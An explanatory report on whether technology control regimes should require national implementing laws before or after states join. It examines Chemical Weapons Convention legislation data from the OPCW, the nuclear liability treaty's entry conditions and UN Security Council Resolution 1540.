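# National implementing legislation as a requirement for joining a technology control regime

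## What does it mean to require a national law for joining a control regime?

A technology control regime is an agreement by which states restrict the making, trade or use of a dangerous technology. Some regimes are binding treaties, like the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which bans an entire class of weapon and places the chemicals used to make it under international inspection. Others are informal, like the Missile Technology Control Regime, whose members have no treaty but apply a shared list of items when they license exports. Both kinds rely on domestic law, because the people who make, sell or smuggle the technology answer to national courts and customs officers, not to an international body. The domestic law that turns a state's international obligation into rules for people and firms is called implementing legislation.

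Regimes differ on when a state must have that law. Some require it before they admit the state, while many treaties let new members pass it after joining. The UN Security Council has demanded laws of every state, whether or not they belong to a regime. The timing matters because a specialised statute takes lawyers, officials and parliamentary time. A low-capacity state, which has too few of these to draft and administer the law without help, may wait years for them. The designers of an international AI agency would face the same choice about when to require national AI laws.

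### Signing, ratifying and acceding

A treaty usually comes to bind a state in stages. The first is signature, which for most large treaties commits the state to rather little. The *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which keeps the official records of several nuclear treaties, defines signature subject to ratification as a sign of willingness to continue the process. The signatory is not yet a party, but it must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose in the meantime.

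Ratification is the later act by which a signatory gives its consent. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Treaty state description* explains that a state that never signed cannot ratify and accedes instead. Accession is a single step, usually open once the treaty is in force, and WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, notes that it has the same legal effect as ratification. In both cases the state deposits a formal instrument with the depositary, the government or organisation that keeps the treaty's records. Deposit is the last point at which entry can be made to depend on the state's laws.

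Once a state has joined, its duty to perform is unconditional. The Government of Canada's *Policy on Tabling of Treaties in Parliament* reproduces two articles of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codifies treaty law. Article 26 obliges parties to perform their treaties in good faith, and Article 27 bars them from using their internal law as an excuse for not doing so. A government that joins before legislating therefore bears the risk that parliament will reject the bill and leave the state in breach.

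### Why a treaty does not reach firms and individuals

The parties to a treaty are states. Richard Guthrie, who writes daily reports on meetings of the Biological Weapons Convention, points out in CBW Events' *National implementation at WG6* (2025) that a state's obligations outlast a change of government, as they did in Syria in 2024, and cover all activity within the state, including private activity. A state can therefore breach the Convention by doing nothing about a private laboratory that makes weapons. But the laboratory's owner is not a party to the Convention, so the police have no offence to charge unless a domestic law forbids the work. Article IV addresses this by obliging each member to take any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent such work in its territory, which Guthrie describes as "a positive obligation to self-enforce a negative obligation".

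Whether a treaty needs a statute to take effect in domestic law depends on the country. *Regional and national approaches*, a teaching module by the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), distinguishes monist from dualist systems. In a monist system, a treaty enters domestic law automatically on ratification, and courts can apply at least some of its provisions directly. In a dualist system, international and domestic law are separate, and a treaty has no domestic effect until a statute gives it one. Britain is dualist, so nobody can invoke a treaty directly in national law there, according to a briefing from the trade policy centre CITP.

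In many countries, some treaties become domestic law automatically and others need legislation. In the United States, this depends on the particular treaty. In *Medellin v. Texas* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether an International Court of Justice ruling against the United States, in a case known as Avena, bound American courts. The Supreme Court accepted that the ruling created an obligation under international law, but held that it was not automatically domestic law, because none of the treaties behind it created binding federal law without implementing legislation, and Congress had passed none.

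Monist systems, too, need national legislation to punish offenders. The counter-terrorism treaties that UNODC discusses oblige states to criminalise certain conduct and to set penalties that reflect its gravity, but none of them names a penalty. Even in the most monist system, a judge can find that the accused did what the treaty forbids and still have no sentence to impose. The same difficulty arises with chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty body for the Chemical Weapons Convention, has circulated a model text that copies the treaty's central prohibition almost word for word but applies it to persons instead of member states, so that it reads "No person shall" develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons.

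### What an implementing law contains

Most such laws have a similar structure, which the chemical weapons statutes show clearly. They open with definitions. An OPCW checklist for legislators lists four that the law should include: chemical weapons, toxic chemicals, precursors, and the purposes that the Convention does not prohibit. The last is especially important because many of the chemicals have ordinary industrial uses, so the intended purpose determines whether someone making them is a legitimate pesticide manufacturer or a criminal.

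The law also sets offences and penalties. In *National Implementation Measures*, VERTIC, a London organisation that helps governments draft these laws, lists the acts to criminalise: making, acquiring, keeping, transferring or using chemical weapons, using riot control agents as a method of warfare, and assisting or encouraging others to do any of these. The OPCW accepts either criminal or administrative sanctions as "penal" legislation.

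The law also sets up licensing, because a ban alone would not show the government who holds the dangerous chemicals. VERTIC's list includes licensing activities that involve the chemicals in the Convention's schedules, including exports and other transfers. It also includes collecting from industry the figures that each state must declare every year.

The Australian Government's *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act 1994* (1994) has a part on weapons offences, followed by a part on permits and notifications for certain facilities. The Act also applies outside Australia, and the Canadian statute reproduced in the Government of Canada's *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation* (2013) has a section on offences committed abroad. Without such a clause, a citizen could avoid the law by doing prohibited work in a neighbouring country that has no such law.

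A state names an office, called its national authority, to carry out the treaty at home and deal with the treaty body. Canada's act gives the authority's representatives powers in connection with inspections and provides for a warrant when someone refuses them entry. According to the OPCW, the authority may be a separate agency in countries with a large chemical industry.

Finally, the law usually lets ministers make regulations, so that the government does not have to go back to parliament for every technical change. The OPCW's *National Legislation Implementation Kit*, a model statute for states to adapt, has a clause on additional regulations and an optional one on amending the list of chemicals.

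Regimes that require a national law seldom prescribe its exact text. In the Leiden thesis *The implementation of international law in the national legal order*, Beenakker (2018) compared treaty regimes on terrorism, health, wildlife and labour and found that most impose minimum requirements and leave states free to go further. States also choose the form of the law. According to UNODC, some governments write a special act, others add a section to the criminal code, and others amend existing provisions one by one.

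This freedom makes compliance hard to judge from outside. Very different laws can meet the same minimum, and identical texts can work quite differently in two countries. Beenakker recounts a dispute among legal scholars about copied rules. Pierre Legrand holds that a rule copied from abroad becomes a meaningless form of words, and Alan Watson replies that massive and successful borrowing is common. Beenakker sides with Watson, but even Watson grants that a borrowed rule is not the same in the country that adopts it.

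### Where the demand can sit

A regime can ask for the law at four different points.

| When the state must have the law | Example | What the state must do | If the law is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before admission | Budapest Convention on Cybercrime | Show a law, or a draft well on its way, before the existing parties agree to invite it | Normally no invitation |
| At deposit of the instrument | Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage | Declare that its law meets the treaty's Annex, unless it already belongs to one of two older liability treaties | The depositary does not accept the instrument |
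| After entry | Chemical Weapons Convention | Pass the law as a member and inform the OPCW | The state stays a member, in breach |
| On all states, members of anything or not | Security Council Resolution 1540 | Adopt laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors | There is no membership to withhold |

Resolution 1540 of 2004 followed an earlier Security Council order of the same type, Resolution 1373 of 2001, which required every state to make the financing of terrorism a crime.

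The nuclear compensation treaty is related to the control regimes more than it is one of them, because it governs who pays after a reactor accident rather than who may build a reactor. The table includes it because its condition for joining is unusually explicit. Under Articles XVIII and XIX of the text published by the IAEA, the depositary may accept an instrument only from a state that is party to the older Paris or Vienna conventions on nuclear liability, or that declares its law to be in line with the Annex. A state with a nuclear installation must also belong to the Convention on Nuclear Safety. Every party must supply a copy of its law, which the depositary circulates to the others.

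The condition continues after entry. If a state relied on the declaration and its law later stops complying, the state must notify the depositary, and its membership ends on the date the law stopped complying.

This is strict on paper, but two features soften it. First, the state certifies itself, since those articles call for a declaration, not an outside review, although the other parties can read the circulated law and the treaty has a procedure for disputes. Second, the burden is lighter for a country with no nuclear installation, which needs only the legislation that lets it meet its own obligations under the treaty, not the full Annex. That is a large concession to low-capacity states, and it shows that a written entry condition can vary between states.

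### Written conditions, unwritten ones and self-imposed ones

Governments can read the nuclear treaty's condition in advance, but the Budapest Convention's condition is unwritten. Article 37 of the Convention, quoted in the Council of Europe's *Accession by States which are not member States* (2022), makes an outside state's accession depend on an invitation and the unanimous consent of the existing parties. The article does not mention domestic law, but the parties can examine a candidate's legislation first because they are free to refuse an invitation. At deposit, the candidate only has to name the authorities that will handle extradition, legal assistance and urgent requests. Because the condition on legislation is a matter of practice, the parties can adapt it to circumstances, either to help a struggling candidate or to keep one out.

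A state may also set the condition for itself, as Canada does in a written policy. The government tables a signed treaty in the House of Commons and waits at least 21 sitting days before it introduces any bill that the treaty needs. It seeks authority to ratify or accede only after Parliament has adopted the bill. The Library of Parliament, the research service for Canadian legislators, states that the executive cannot ratify until measures are in place to implement the agreement in Canadian law. However, ministers can ask the prime minister for an exemption when ratification is urgent. The exemption applies to the paragraph that requires legislation before ratification, though its wording covers only the tabling of the treaty.

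Other governments do much the same, some more strictly than others. In Australia, any necessary legislation passes both Houses before the treaty enters into force for the country, according to the foreign ministry's guidance, *Australia’s treaty-making process*. Australia's chemical weapons act dates from 1994, three years before the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force. In Britain, the foreign ministry's practice is to have the legislation in place before ratification, but the UK Parliament's *Scrutiny of international agreements* notes that this is not always the case.

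Britain followed the practice with the nuclear compensation treaty. Because it was already a party to the Paris Convention, the treaty did not require Britain to make a declaration about its law. Parliament legislated in 2023 anyway, and regulations followed in 2025. In *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage*, the energy minister, Shanks (2025), told the House of Commons that Britain's instrument for joining the treaty went to the IAEA on 3 October 2025. According to the UK government's *Notice of commencement* (2026), the treaty and the amended domestic law both took effect for Britain on 1 January 2026.

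Some states require themselves to pass implementing laws before they join a treaty, which makes it harder to judge a regime's effect from the record. When Canada or Australia joins a treaty with its law already passed, the treaty's deadline has little to do with it. Counting the members that have laws therefore overstates the regime's effect.

### Two opposing expectations

There are two reasons to require the law before admission. The first is that, under Article 27, a state that joins without the law can be in breach from its first day, and its neighbours may be relying on controls that do not exist. Guthrie argues that a treaty without effective implementation is essentially a declaration of intent, and that states struggle to make accurate declarations without such implementation. The second is that existing members have more leverage while the candidate still wants to join. UNODC observes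 that international law has few effective means of enforcement and depends mostly on political and diplomatic encouragement, so after admission members can mostly only remind the state of its obligations.

However, requiring a law early may keep out states that would have learned by joining. The OPCW acknowledges that some of its members have little domestic experience with the Convention's subject matter. Since 1997 it has supported thousands of participants through courses, workshops and meetings, and the courses have gradually moved from drafting legislation to later problems. This shift is weak evidence that members learned to draft after they joined, since a training programme can change its subjects for other reasons. Guthrie also reports clear benefits from regular workshops for the officials who serve as national contact points under the Biological Weapons Convention.

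A law-first rule can also exclude a state for reasons unrelated to its capacity. Australia, a wealthy state with plenty of lawyers, did not ratify the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in the early 1970s because, as the Parliament of Australia records, the Human Rights Bill 1973 failed to pass. The Covenant is a human rights treaty, but a law-first rule in a control regime would exclude states in the same way.

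Much of the disagreement is about whether a state must be a member to get help. If non-members can get the same drafting assistance, requiring a law before admission does little more than delay them. VERTIC, for example, offers its help free of charge. But if training, contacts and peer pressure come only with membership, the requirement excludes the states that need them most.

The two expectations also predict different things. If passing a law early makes members reliable, regimes that let members legislate after entry should still have some with no law many years later, and regimes that require a law beforehand should have members that apply theirs. If states learn by joining, the regimes that ask for a law later should have more poor and small members, and those members should catch up. Both could be partly true. Comparing the regimes may not settle the question, because a government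 that passes a law to gain admission might have passed it anyway.

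## Has the Chemical Weapons Convention got its members to pass the laws it requires?

Most members have passed the laws the Convention requires, though it has taken a long time. The Convention came into force in April 1997. By 31 July 2025, 166 of its 193 members had reported some implementing legislation to the OPCW, and 130 of those had laws with every element the OPCW checks for in all members. The other 27 had reported no law. These counts come from the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025). The OPCW has published this report every year since 2013 using the same criteria, so readers can track how quickly members pass laws and which members still have none.

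### What Article VII requires

Paragraph 1 of Article VII sets out the main duty, which is to adopt the measures needed to carry out the Convention, "in accordance with its constitutional processes". Each member must forbid people and companies on its territory to do anything that the Convention forbids to the state itself, and must back the ban with penal legislation. It must not permit such activity anywhere else under its control. It must also extend its penal law to its own nationals wherever they are. This last duty covers only individuals, so a chemist who makes nerve agent abroad breaks their own country's law, but the company that employs them may not.

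Paragraph 2 of Article VII obliges members to cooperate and give one another legal assistance, and paragraph 3 obliges them to put the safety of people and the environment first. Paragraph 4 requires each member to name a national authority, and all but Somalia have now done so. Paragraph 5 requires each member to tell the OPCW what legislative and administrative measures it has taken. Paragraph 6 covers confidential information, and paragraph 7 covers cooperation with the OPCW's staff.

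Article VII sets no deadline for passing these laws, and its reference to constitutional processes lets each parliament work at its own speed. But a new member must submit its first declarations of chemicals and plants within thirty days, and it will struggle to make them accurately if no law requires firms to report. So although a state can join without a law, in practice it needs one almost immediately afterwards.

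In 2013 the members agreed on what a basic law should contain. The OPCW calls these elements the initial measures, and there are seven:

1. definitions of the Convention's terms;
2. controls on toxic and scheduled chemicals (those on the Convention's three lists), including reports on imports and exports of the scheduled ones;
3. prohibitions on the forbidden activities;
4. penalties for breaking the law;
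5. application of the penal law outside the country's territory;
6. a legal basis for issuing regulations;
7. a national authority.

The seven measures are the minimum for a state that has no chemical weapons and no chemical plants that it must declare to the OPCW. States that have either must adopt further measures, depending on what they have. They need legal powers to make plants declare their production, license facilities that make Schedule 1 chemicals (the most tightly controlled list), let inspectors in, and protect confidential information obtained during inspections. A country with a large chemical industry therefore needs a much longer law than a country with none.

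By July 2025, 126 members had at least one additional measure. Some of them had never reported a declarable plant, and may have these measures because it is easier to adopt a model statute whole than to trim it.

However, even the poorest island state with no factories must adopt all seven initial measures, including the reporting system for trade in scheduled chemicals. OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2020) acknowledges that small island states have no large chemical industries and trade little in chemicals, but holds that the Convention cannot be fully implemented without these states. One reasonable argument for that position is that a smuggler can use a port in a country with no chemical plants. But the OPCW asks a lot of governments whose chemical risk is small.

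### The 2003 action plan and its missed target

Rich countries could be slow to legislate too. The United States ratified the Convention in April 1997, days before it came into force, but Congress did not pass the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act until October 1998. For those eighteen months, the United States had chemical weapons and a huge chemical industry but no statute to make its firms supply the data it had to report to the OPCW. If countries had been required to pass the law before joining, the United States could not have been a member at the start, unless the prospect of exclusion had made Congress act faster.

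By October 2003, six years after the Convention took effect, only about a third of members had reported legislation covering all the key areas. That month the Conference of the States Parties, the yearly meeting of all members, adopted an action plan that asked members without laws to set target dates and to finish by the Conference's November 2005 session. It also asked every member to send in the full text of its legislation.

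Many of the required laws were still missing when the target date passed. The 2003 plan allowed the Conference to decide on measures to secure compliance at its 2005 session, but on 11 November 2005 the Conference adopted a follow-up decision instead. Further decisions in 2007 and 2008 each asked members to help one another. In December 2009 the Conference invited the Secretariat, the OPCW's permanent staff, to report on Article VII every year, which in effect replaced the deadline with a yearly count. Members replaced the criteria for the count in 2013 because they considered the old ones obsolete and ineffective.

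Article XII of the Convention allows the OPCW's Conference of the States Parties to restrict or suspend the rights of a member that fails to fix a compliance problem. The Conference has never done this to a state for lacking a law, and members have been reluctant even to criticise such states. In a report from the 2013 Review Conference, CBW Events noted concern that countries might be criticised for slow progress. The final text on national implementation used phrases such as "called upon" and "encouraged".

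Syria is the only member to have lost its rights, in April 2021, over undeclared weapons and facilities. According to SNHR, a Syrian human rights monitoring group, the decision made the return of those rights depend on the Director-General confirming that Syria had completed the measures required of it in July 2020. SNHR argues that Syria had not fully met this condition. The OPCW nevertheless restored Syria's vote in July 2026 (Hiru News, *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights*, 2026). Syria was also one of the 27 members with no reported legislation in July 2025, but this played no part in its suspension.

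The Secretariat offers help and sends reminders instead of imposing penalties. Article VIII of the Convention, quoted in OPCW (2015), makes technical assistance to members one of its tasks. In the year to July 2025, the Secretariat's lawyers commented on draft or existing laws from six members. It also brought 23 African states together for a conference where delegates used role play to practise answering colleagues who saw no need for a law. It invited a delegation from the Marshall Islands, including three members of parliament, to The Hague to discuss their bill, and the delegation committed to seeing it through. Members also pair up, and officials from India and Kenya exchanged visits in the same year.

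Diplomatic discussion of Article VII also continues. It was on the agenda of the Executive Council, the OPCW's smaller governing body, in October 2025 (OPCW, 2025). At the Conference that November, *Promoting national implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Walsh, Renaudin and colleagues, 2025), a joint statement by VERTIC and the African research centre AFRICSIS, still reminded delegates that the article obliges every member to legislate. At the Council's March 2026 session, a Peruvian diplomat reported on her consultations about the article (OPCW, 2026).

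### How fast the laws have arrived

The annual reports give the following counts. The first row has fewer members because four states have joined since.

| Year | Members | Any implementing legislation | All seven initial measures | Some of the seven | None reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 189 | 142 | 107 | 35 | 47 |
| 2019 | 193 | 160 | 119 | 41 | 33 |
| 2020 | 193 | 158 | 119 | 39 | 35 |
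| 2021 | 193 | 158 | 118 | 40 | 35 |
| 2024 | 193 | 164 | 128 | 36 | 29 |
| 2025 | 193 | 166 | 130 | 36 | 27 |

Between 2013 and 2019, the number of members with any legislation rose by 18. Over the next six years it rose by only six. The number with complete laws grew more steadily, by 12 in the first period and 11 in the second. So most of the recent progress has come from members filling gaps in laws they already had, rather than passing a first law.

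The slowdown may be somewhat exaggerated. The number of members with a law fell by two between 2019 and 2020, when the Secretariat corrected the status of several states after reviewing their legal texts. Counting from 2021, the number rose by eight in four years, or two a year.

The last of the 27 members still to pass a law would do so around 2039 at a rate of two a year, or around 2052 at one a year. At the average pace since 2013, all 193 members would not have complete laws until the late 2050s.

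These are straight-line projections, and they could be wrong in either direction. The members still without a law are presumably the hardest cases, which would make the projections too optimistic. But 25 of the 27 have told the OPCW that they have a draft, and a few drafts could pass in the same year.

A draft is poor evidence that a country will soon pass a law, though. The OPCW notes that some drafts have been stalled for years. The Gambia, the Niger and Somalia have dropped theirs and plan to start again. The OPCW lists Equatorial Guinea as having a draft under consideration, but its last update from that country dates from 2007.

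It is also hard to tell how many of these laws exist because of the Convention. Some states, like Australia, have a policy of legislating before joining, and the Security Council has demanded overlapping laws since 2004.

### How far the counts can be trusted

The counts depend on what governments report about themselves. Each spring the Secretariat sends all members a diplomatic note and a form. If a member does not answer, the Secretariat generally carries over its status from earlier years, so some entries are now very old. Kiribati and Niue are listed as having complete laws based on updates from 2010, and the Comoros based on one from 2011.

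The members without reported legislation matter most for the count, but they are the least likely to reply. Only 9 of these 27 answered the 2025 note, compared with 136 of all 193 members. The year before, 14 of the 29 members then in this group had answered, according to OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2024). The Secretariat also gets information in other ways, such as at workshops, and its list shows a 2025 update for 16 of the 27. But the category includes both members that have said they have no law and members that have not provided the information. Nine of the 27 have never made a submission under paragraph 5. One or two may well have a relevant provision in a criminal code that nobody has sent to the OPCW.

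Better reporting can also raise the count without any new legislation. The Secretariat received 53 replies in both 2014 and 2015, and 140 in 2024. Some of the rise in the count since 2015 could come from existing laws that the OPCW has only now heard about. In 2025 the Secretariat moved two members, the Philippines and Samoa, into the complete group after considering their latest submissions and reviewing the information on their legal frameworks. Those moves could reflect new provisions or a better reading of old ones.

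States may also have more legislation than they report. Several governments have told the Secretariat that they have no full overview of their own laws on the subject, because ministries do not always tell the national authority what they have passed. Some have reported less complete legislation than in an earlier year, and the Secretariat has had to ask them which report was right.

The OPCW credits 177 members in 2013 with one of the additional measures, controls for making the initial declarations about industry. This looks odd, because only 142 members had reported any implementing legislation at that time. By 2025 the figure for these controls had fallen to 159. It seems more likely that the Secretariat changed how it judged the answers than that 18 countries repealed their controls.

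The Secretariat has the texts of some or all measures from 159 members, so it can check at least some of the legislation in most member states. At least seven of the 166 members listed with reported legislation have therefore not supplied a text.

A complete law can also go out of date. In November 2019 the Conference changed Schedule 1, and the change bound every member from 7 June 2020. Five years later, 82 members had brought it into domestic law, some without having to do anything, and 12 were working on it. The other 99 had either not acted or not told the OPCW. Of those 99, 27 have no reported legislation, and the other 72 have laws that may not cover the newest scheduled chemicals. Some countries copy the schedules into their statutes and must amend them after each change, while others refer directly to the Convention's annex and may not need to.

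### Who the 27 are and what holds them back

The gaps are concentrated in certain regions. The OPCW sorts its members into five groups, and the 2025 figures for each are as follows.

| Regional group | Members | All seven initial measures | Some | None reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| Western European and other states | 29 | 26 | 3 | 0 |
| Asia | 56 | 38 | 11 | 7 |
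| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 18 | 11 | 4 |
| Africa | 52 | 25 | 11 | 16 |

Of the sixteen African states, six are in West Africa (Sierra Leone, Guinea, Guinea-Bissau, the Gambia, Benin and the Niger) and four in East Africa (Kenya, Tanzania, Somalia and Eritrea). The others are Malawi, Mozambique and Eswatini in the south, Chad and Equatorial Guinea in the centre, and Libya in the north. The seven in the Asian group are Afghanistan, the Marshall Islands, Papua New Guinea, Solomon Islands, Syria, Tonga and Tuvalu. The remaining four are the Bahamas, Barbados, Haiti and Jamaica. Several of the 27 have been through war or the collapse of a government, and nine are island states in the Pacific or the Caribbean. Eritrea and Papua New Guinea are the only two for which the OPCW has no record of a draft law.

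These 27 states have been members for between eleven and 28 years, so membership has had time to prompt them to legislate. Five (Equatorial Guinea, Eswatini, Kenya, the Niger and Papua New Guinea) have been members since the Convention came into force, and thirteen had joined by the end of 2000. The most recent to join was Syria, in October 2013.

The OPCW's list gives each member's entry date, which allows a rough test of that idea. Of the 87 members present from the first day, 74 (85%) now have complete laws, compared with 56 (53%) of the 106 that joined later. The founders have had longest to work on their laws, which could explain the difference, but they were probably also the states with the most interest in the treaty and the officials to follow it up. None of the seven states that have joined since Iraq did in February 2009 has a complete law, though all have had at least seven years.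 Four have passed part of one. War and upheaval may account for some of this, since the seven include Somalia, Syria and Myanmar.

Poverty alone does not explain which members lack complete laws. The OPCW lists Burundi, the Central African Republic, Liberia and Yemen as having complete laws. The Bahamas and Barbados, which are far richer, have reported none. Iceland, Kuwait and Bahrain have only partial laws. For the three Western members with gaps, Andorra, Iceland and San Marino, the Secretariat describes the difficulty as one of priority.

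The Secretariat describes similar problems in the other countries. In some, the law ranks below more pressing business. In others, an election replaces the ministers whom the Secretariat had persuaded, and it has to begin again. Ministries disagree or do not coordinate, and in several countries the officials who knew the file move on and leave no records. Only "a few countries", according to OPCW, report that they lack the technical expertise to prepare a draft. Governments may not like to admit this, so the true number could be higher. Still, 25 of the 27 have reported a draft, which fits the Secretariat's account. With a model statute available and lawyers in The Hague ready to review the text, writing the law seems easier than getting a cabinet and a parliament to spend time on chemical weapons in a country that has none.

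## Can the UN Security Council oblige every state to legislate?

Nearly every government has acted as though the UN Security Council can oblige states to legislate. *Resolution 1540 (2004)* requires all states to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors, meaning people and groups not acting under a state's lawful authority. A state cannot escape this requirement by leaving a weapons treaty. By November 2025, 185 of the UN's 193 members had reported on their response. But reporting is much easier than legislating, and in 2016 the committee that monitors the resolution had found evidence for only 48% of the measures it looks for.

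### What the resolution demands

The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it respond to threats to international peace with measures that bind every UN member. In such resolutions, states must carry out what the Council "decides", but the phrase "calls upon" usually introduces a request.

The first three operative paragraphs (the numbered ones after the preamble) all use the word "decides". Paragraph 1 forbids states to give any form of support to non-state actors that try to obtain or use these weapons or the missiles and other systems that deliver them. Paragraph 2 requires every state to adopt and enforce "appropriate effective laws" against making, acquiring, possessing, developing, transporting, transferring or using the weapons. The laws must also cover attempts, as well as accomplices, helpers and financiers.

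Paragraph 3 requires much more work. States must account for sensitive materials, guard them, police their borders against smugglers and brokers, and control exports. The export controls must also cover transit, re-exports, financing, transport and end users. A parliament can write paragraph 2's bans into a few lines of the criminal code, but these controls need licensing officers, trained customs staff and usually a list of controlled goods.

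A footnote defines the materials as those covered by "relevant multilateral treaties and arrangements" or included on national control lists. "Arrangements" seems to include informal groups like the Missile Technology Control Regime. If so, lists that a few dozen governments drew up help define what every government must control.

In paragraph 4 of Resolution 1540, the Council set up a committee of all its members, now known as the 1540 Committee, and asked each state for a first report within six months. *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, a guide by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, describes reporting as an obligation. But the resolution only "calls upon" states to report, so a state that never does is probably not in breach for that reason alone.

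The resolution sets no penalty for states that lack the required laws. The Council said only that it would monitor implementation closely and take further decisions if necessary. In paragraph 7, it recognised that some states lack the legal infrastructure, experience or money, and invited other states to help them on request.

### The Council as legislator

The Council held an open debate on the draft on 22 April 2004, six days before the vote. The critics included Pakistan, which had a seat on the Council, and India, which did not. Both have nuclear weapons and have never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

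The objecting states argued that states normally take on legal duties by consent. Governments negotiate a treaty, and a parliament can refuse it. Here the Council's fifteen members, five of them permanent and holding a veto, were writing a general rule with no end date and requiring every other state to change its criminal law. The objectors held that the Charter empowers the Council to deal with particular crises, and that a permanent rule about a type of danger belongs in a treaty. Some states added that the five permanent members, all nuclear powers, were accepting no new duty to disarm.

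Supporters argued that every state had consented by joining the UN, since Article 25 of the Charter commits members to carry out the Council's decisions. The Charter also lets the Council determine what counts as a threat to peace, and does not require the threat to come from one country. Supporters also pointed to a gap in the weapons treaties, which bind states but not private dealers. Only months earlier, the exposure of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's network had shown how much nuclear technology such dealers could sell. A new treaty would have taken years, and the countries where smugglers operate might not have joined it.

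The text also contains concessions to the critics. States are to legislate "in accordance with their national procedures" and can decide for themselves what is appropriate. Under paragraph 5, nothing in the resolution alters rights and obligations under the nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties. According to the Security Council's record of the adoption meeting, the French delegate said the sponsors had improved the text through dialogue. The Council adopted the resolution unanimously, with Pakistan voting in favour although it had criticised its method.

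The supporters seem to have the better legal argument, because the Charter does not limit the Council to temporary measures. The objection is stronger in practice. The Council can bind a state but cannot make its parliament pass a bill, and in a dualist country the resolution has no domestic effect until parliament legislates. Canadian ministers who want to join a treaty normally have to win parliament's support first. Under Resolution 1540 the duty to legislate came first in every country, so a parliament that refuses puts the state in breach of a rule it had no chance to reject.

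Governments have mostly stopped arguing about the principle. The Council used the same method in 2014, when it ordered all states to criminalize travel abroad for terrorism. It has renewed the 1540 Committee's mandate several times, most recently in November 2022, when it extended the mandate to 30 November 2032. At the Council's briefing in March 2026, every member stressed the continuing relevance of Resolution 1540, according to *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA).

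However, this support is for a committee that only encourages and advises. WorldECR's *Resolution 1540 renewal ‘shows Security Council flexibility’* (2022) reports an American complaint that one Council member had blocked stronger tools for the committee, and a Russian reply. Governments that accept the committee as it is might well resist one that punished them.

### Who has reported

Most states missed the six-month reporting target of October 2004, and 25 had still never reported in 2011. The 1540 Committee's *Review of the status of implementation of UN SC resolution 1540 (2004)* (2016) counted 17 in April 2016, 13 of them African. A report from Mozambique eventually brought the number of reporting states to 185, according to the United Nations' meetings coverage. The number was still 185 at the time of the 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair* (2025) in November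 2025. The Committee had written to the other eight states again that September.

Many states reported once and then stopped. The Committee had received 430 reports by April 2016, 331 of them between 2004 and 2008, and 63 states had sent only one. The total had reached 539 by August 2025, according to the 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair of the Committee* (2025). The 193 states have therefore sent about 12 reports a year between them since 2016.

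The Committee also encourages states to write voluntary action plans that set out what they intend to do and in what order. It had received 25 plans by April 2016 and 48 by 2025. Those 48 came from 39 states, so about four in five UN members had never sent one.

### What the matrices count

The 1540 Committee can assess each state without waiting for new reports. Its experts keep a matrix for each state, a long table in which each field stands for one element of the resolution, such as a ban on acquiring biological weapons. According to the Committee's web page *1540 Matrices*, the experts fill in the fields from the state's reports and other official government information, the state can comment on the draft, and the Committee publishes the approved matrix only if the state agrees.

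An "X" means the Committee considers that the state has taken a relevant step or cited a legal basis for one. A question mark means the law cited may be incomplete or irrelevant. "NA" means the state has declared in a binding instrument that it has no such materials or facilities. A blank means the Committee lacks the information to enter anything else.

So, as the Committee warns, an "X" does not show that the state has fully met its obligation. It also does not show that anyone applies the law, and a blank does not prove that there is no law. The Committee says that the matrices are not a tool for measuring compliance, though it called them an important means of measuring progress in its 2016 review.

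With those limits, the figures show continued but slowing growth. The average state had 93 filled fields in 2008, the year before the first comprehensive review. It had 134 in 2011 and 159 in 2016, when the maximum was 332. The average rose by about 14 fields a year from 2008 to 2011 and by five a year from 2011 to 2016. In 2016, 17 states had more than 300 fields filled, while 110 had 150 or fewer.

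Part of the growth comes from better record-keeping. According to the 2016 review, some of its new entries are for laws that states passed before 2010 but earlier matrices missed. Some entries from 2010 had disappeared. The experts were also relying increasingly on public sources because so few states were sending reports.

The 2022 comprehensive review again found significant progress, according to the Committee's chair. But the Committee had cut the number of fields in the template in 2017, so shares from before and after that change are not quite comparable. The 1540 Committee (2025) told member states at an open briefing in October 2025 that the next review is due before December 2027. It has already begun updating the matrices and has asked states to send new information by the end of May 2026. The Committee still had vacancies among its experts in March 2026, and because it did not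 yet have a chair for the year, the United States gave the annual briefing as Council president.

### Does the resolution get laws that a treaty would not?

In 2016 the Committee credited 175 states with a legal ban on the use of chemical weapons by non-state actors, but three years later the OPCW listed only 160 members with any implementing legislation. The Committee probably counts more generously, since its review accepts constitutions that make treaties directly applicable, as well as general criminal and counter-terrorism laws. A counter-terrorism law usually requires proof of terrorist intent, which Resolution 1540 does not, so such a law would not cover a dealer who sells nerve agent purely for money.

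The figures below, from the same review, are the number of states with a legal ban, followed by the number with penalties or other means of enforcing it.

| Activity by non-state actors | Nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | 146 / 117 | 161 / 142 | 129 / 105 |
| Use | 151 / 139 | 175 / 159 | 152 / 135 |
| Transport | 110 / 104 | 106 / 106 | 97 / 95 |
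| Financing | 158 / 155 | 166 / 161 | 161 / 156 |
| Means of delivery | 41 / 37 | 116 / 93 | 105 / 68 |

The gaps between the paired numbers reflect states that ban an activity but set no penalties for it. In 29 states, the Committee found a ban on making nuclear weapons but no means of enforcing it.

A few of the resolution's demands appear in no treaty, so the table also allows a rough test of what the resolution achieves by itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention does not require states to ban transporting chemical weapons, and in 2016 only 106 states had done so, far fewer than had banned manufacture or use. Even fewer had banned nuclear means of delivery, which neither the nuclear treaties nor the counter-terrorism treaties cover. The number rose only from 40 in 2011 to 41 in 2016.

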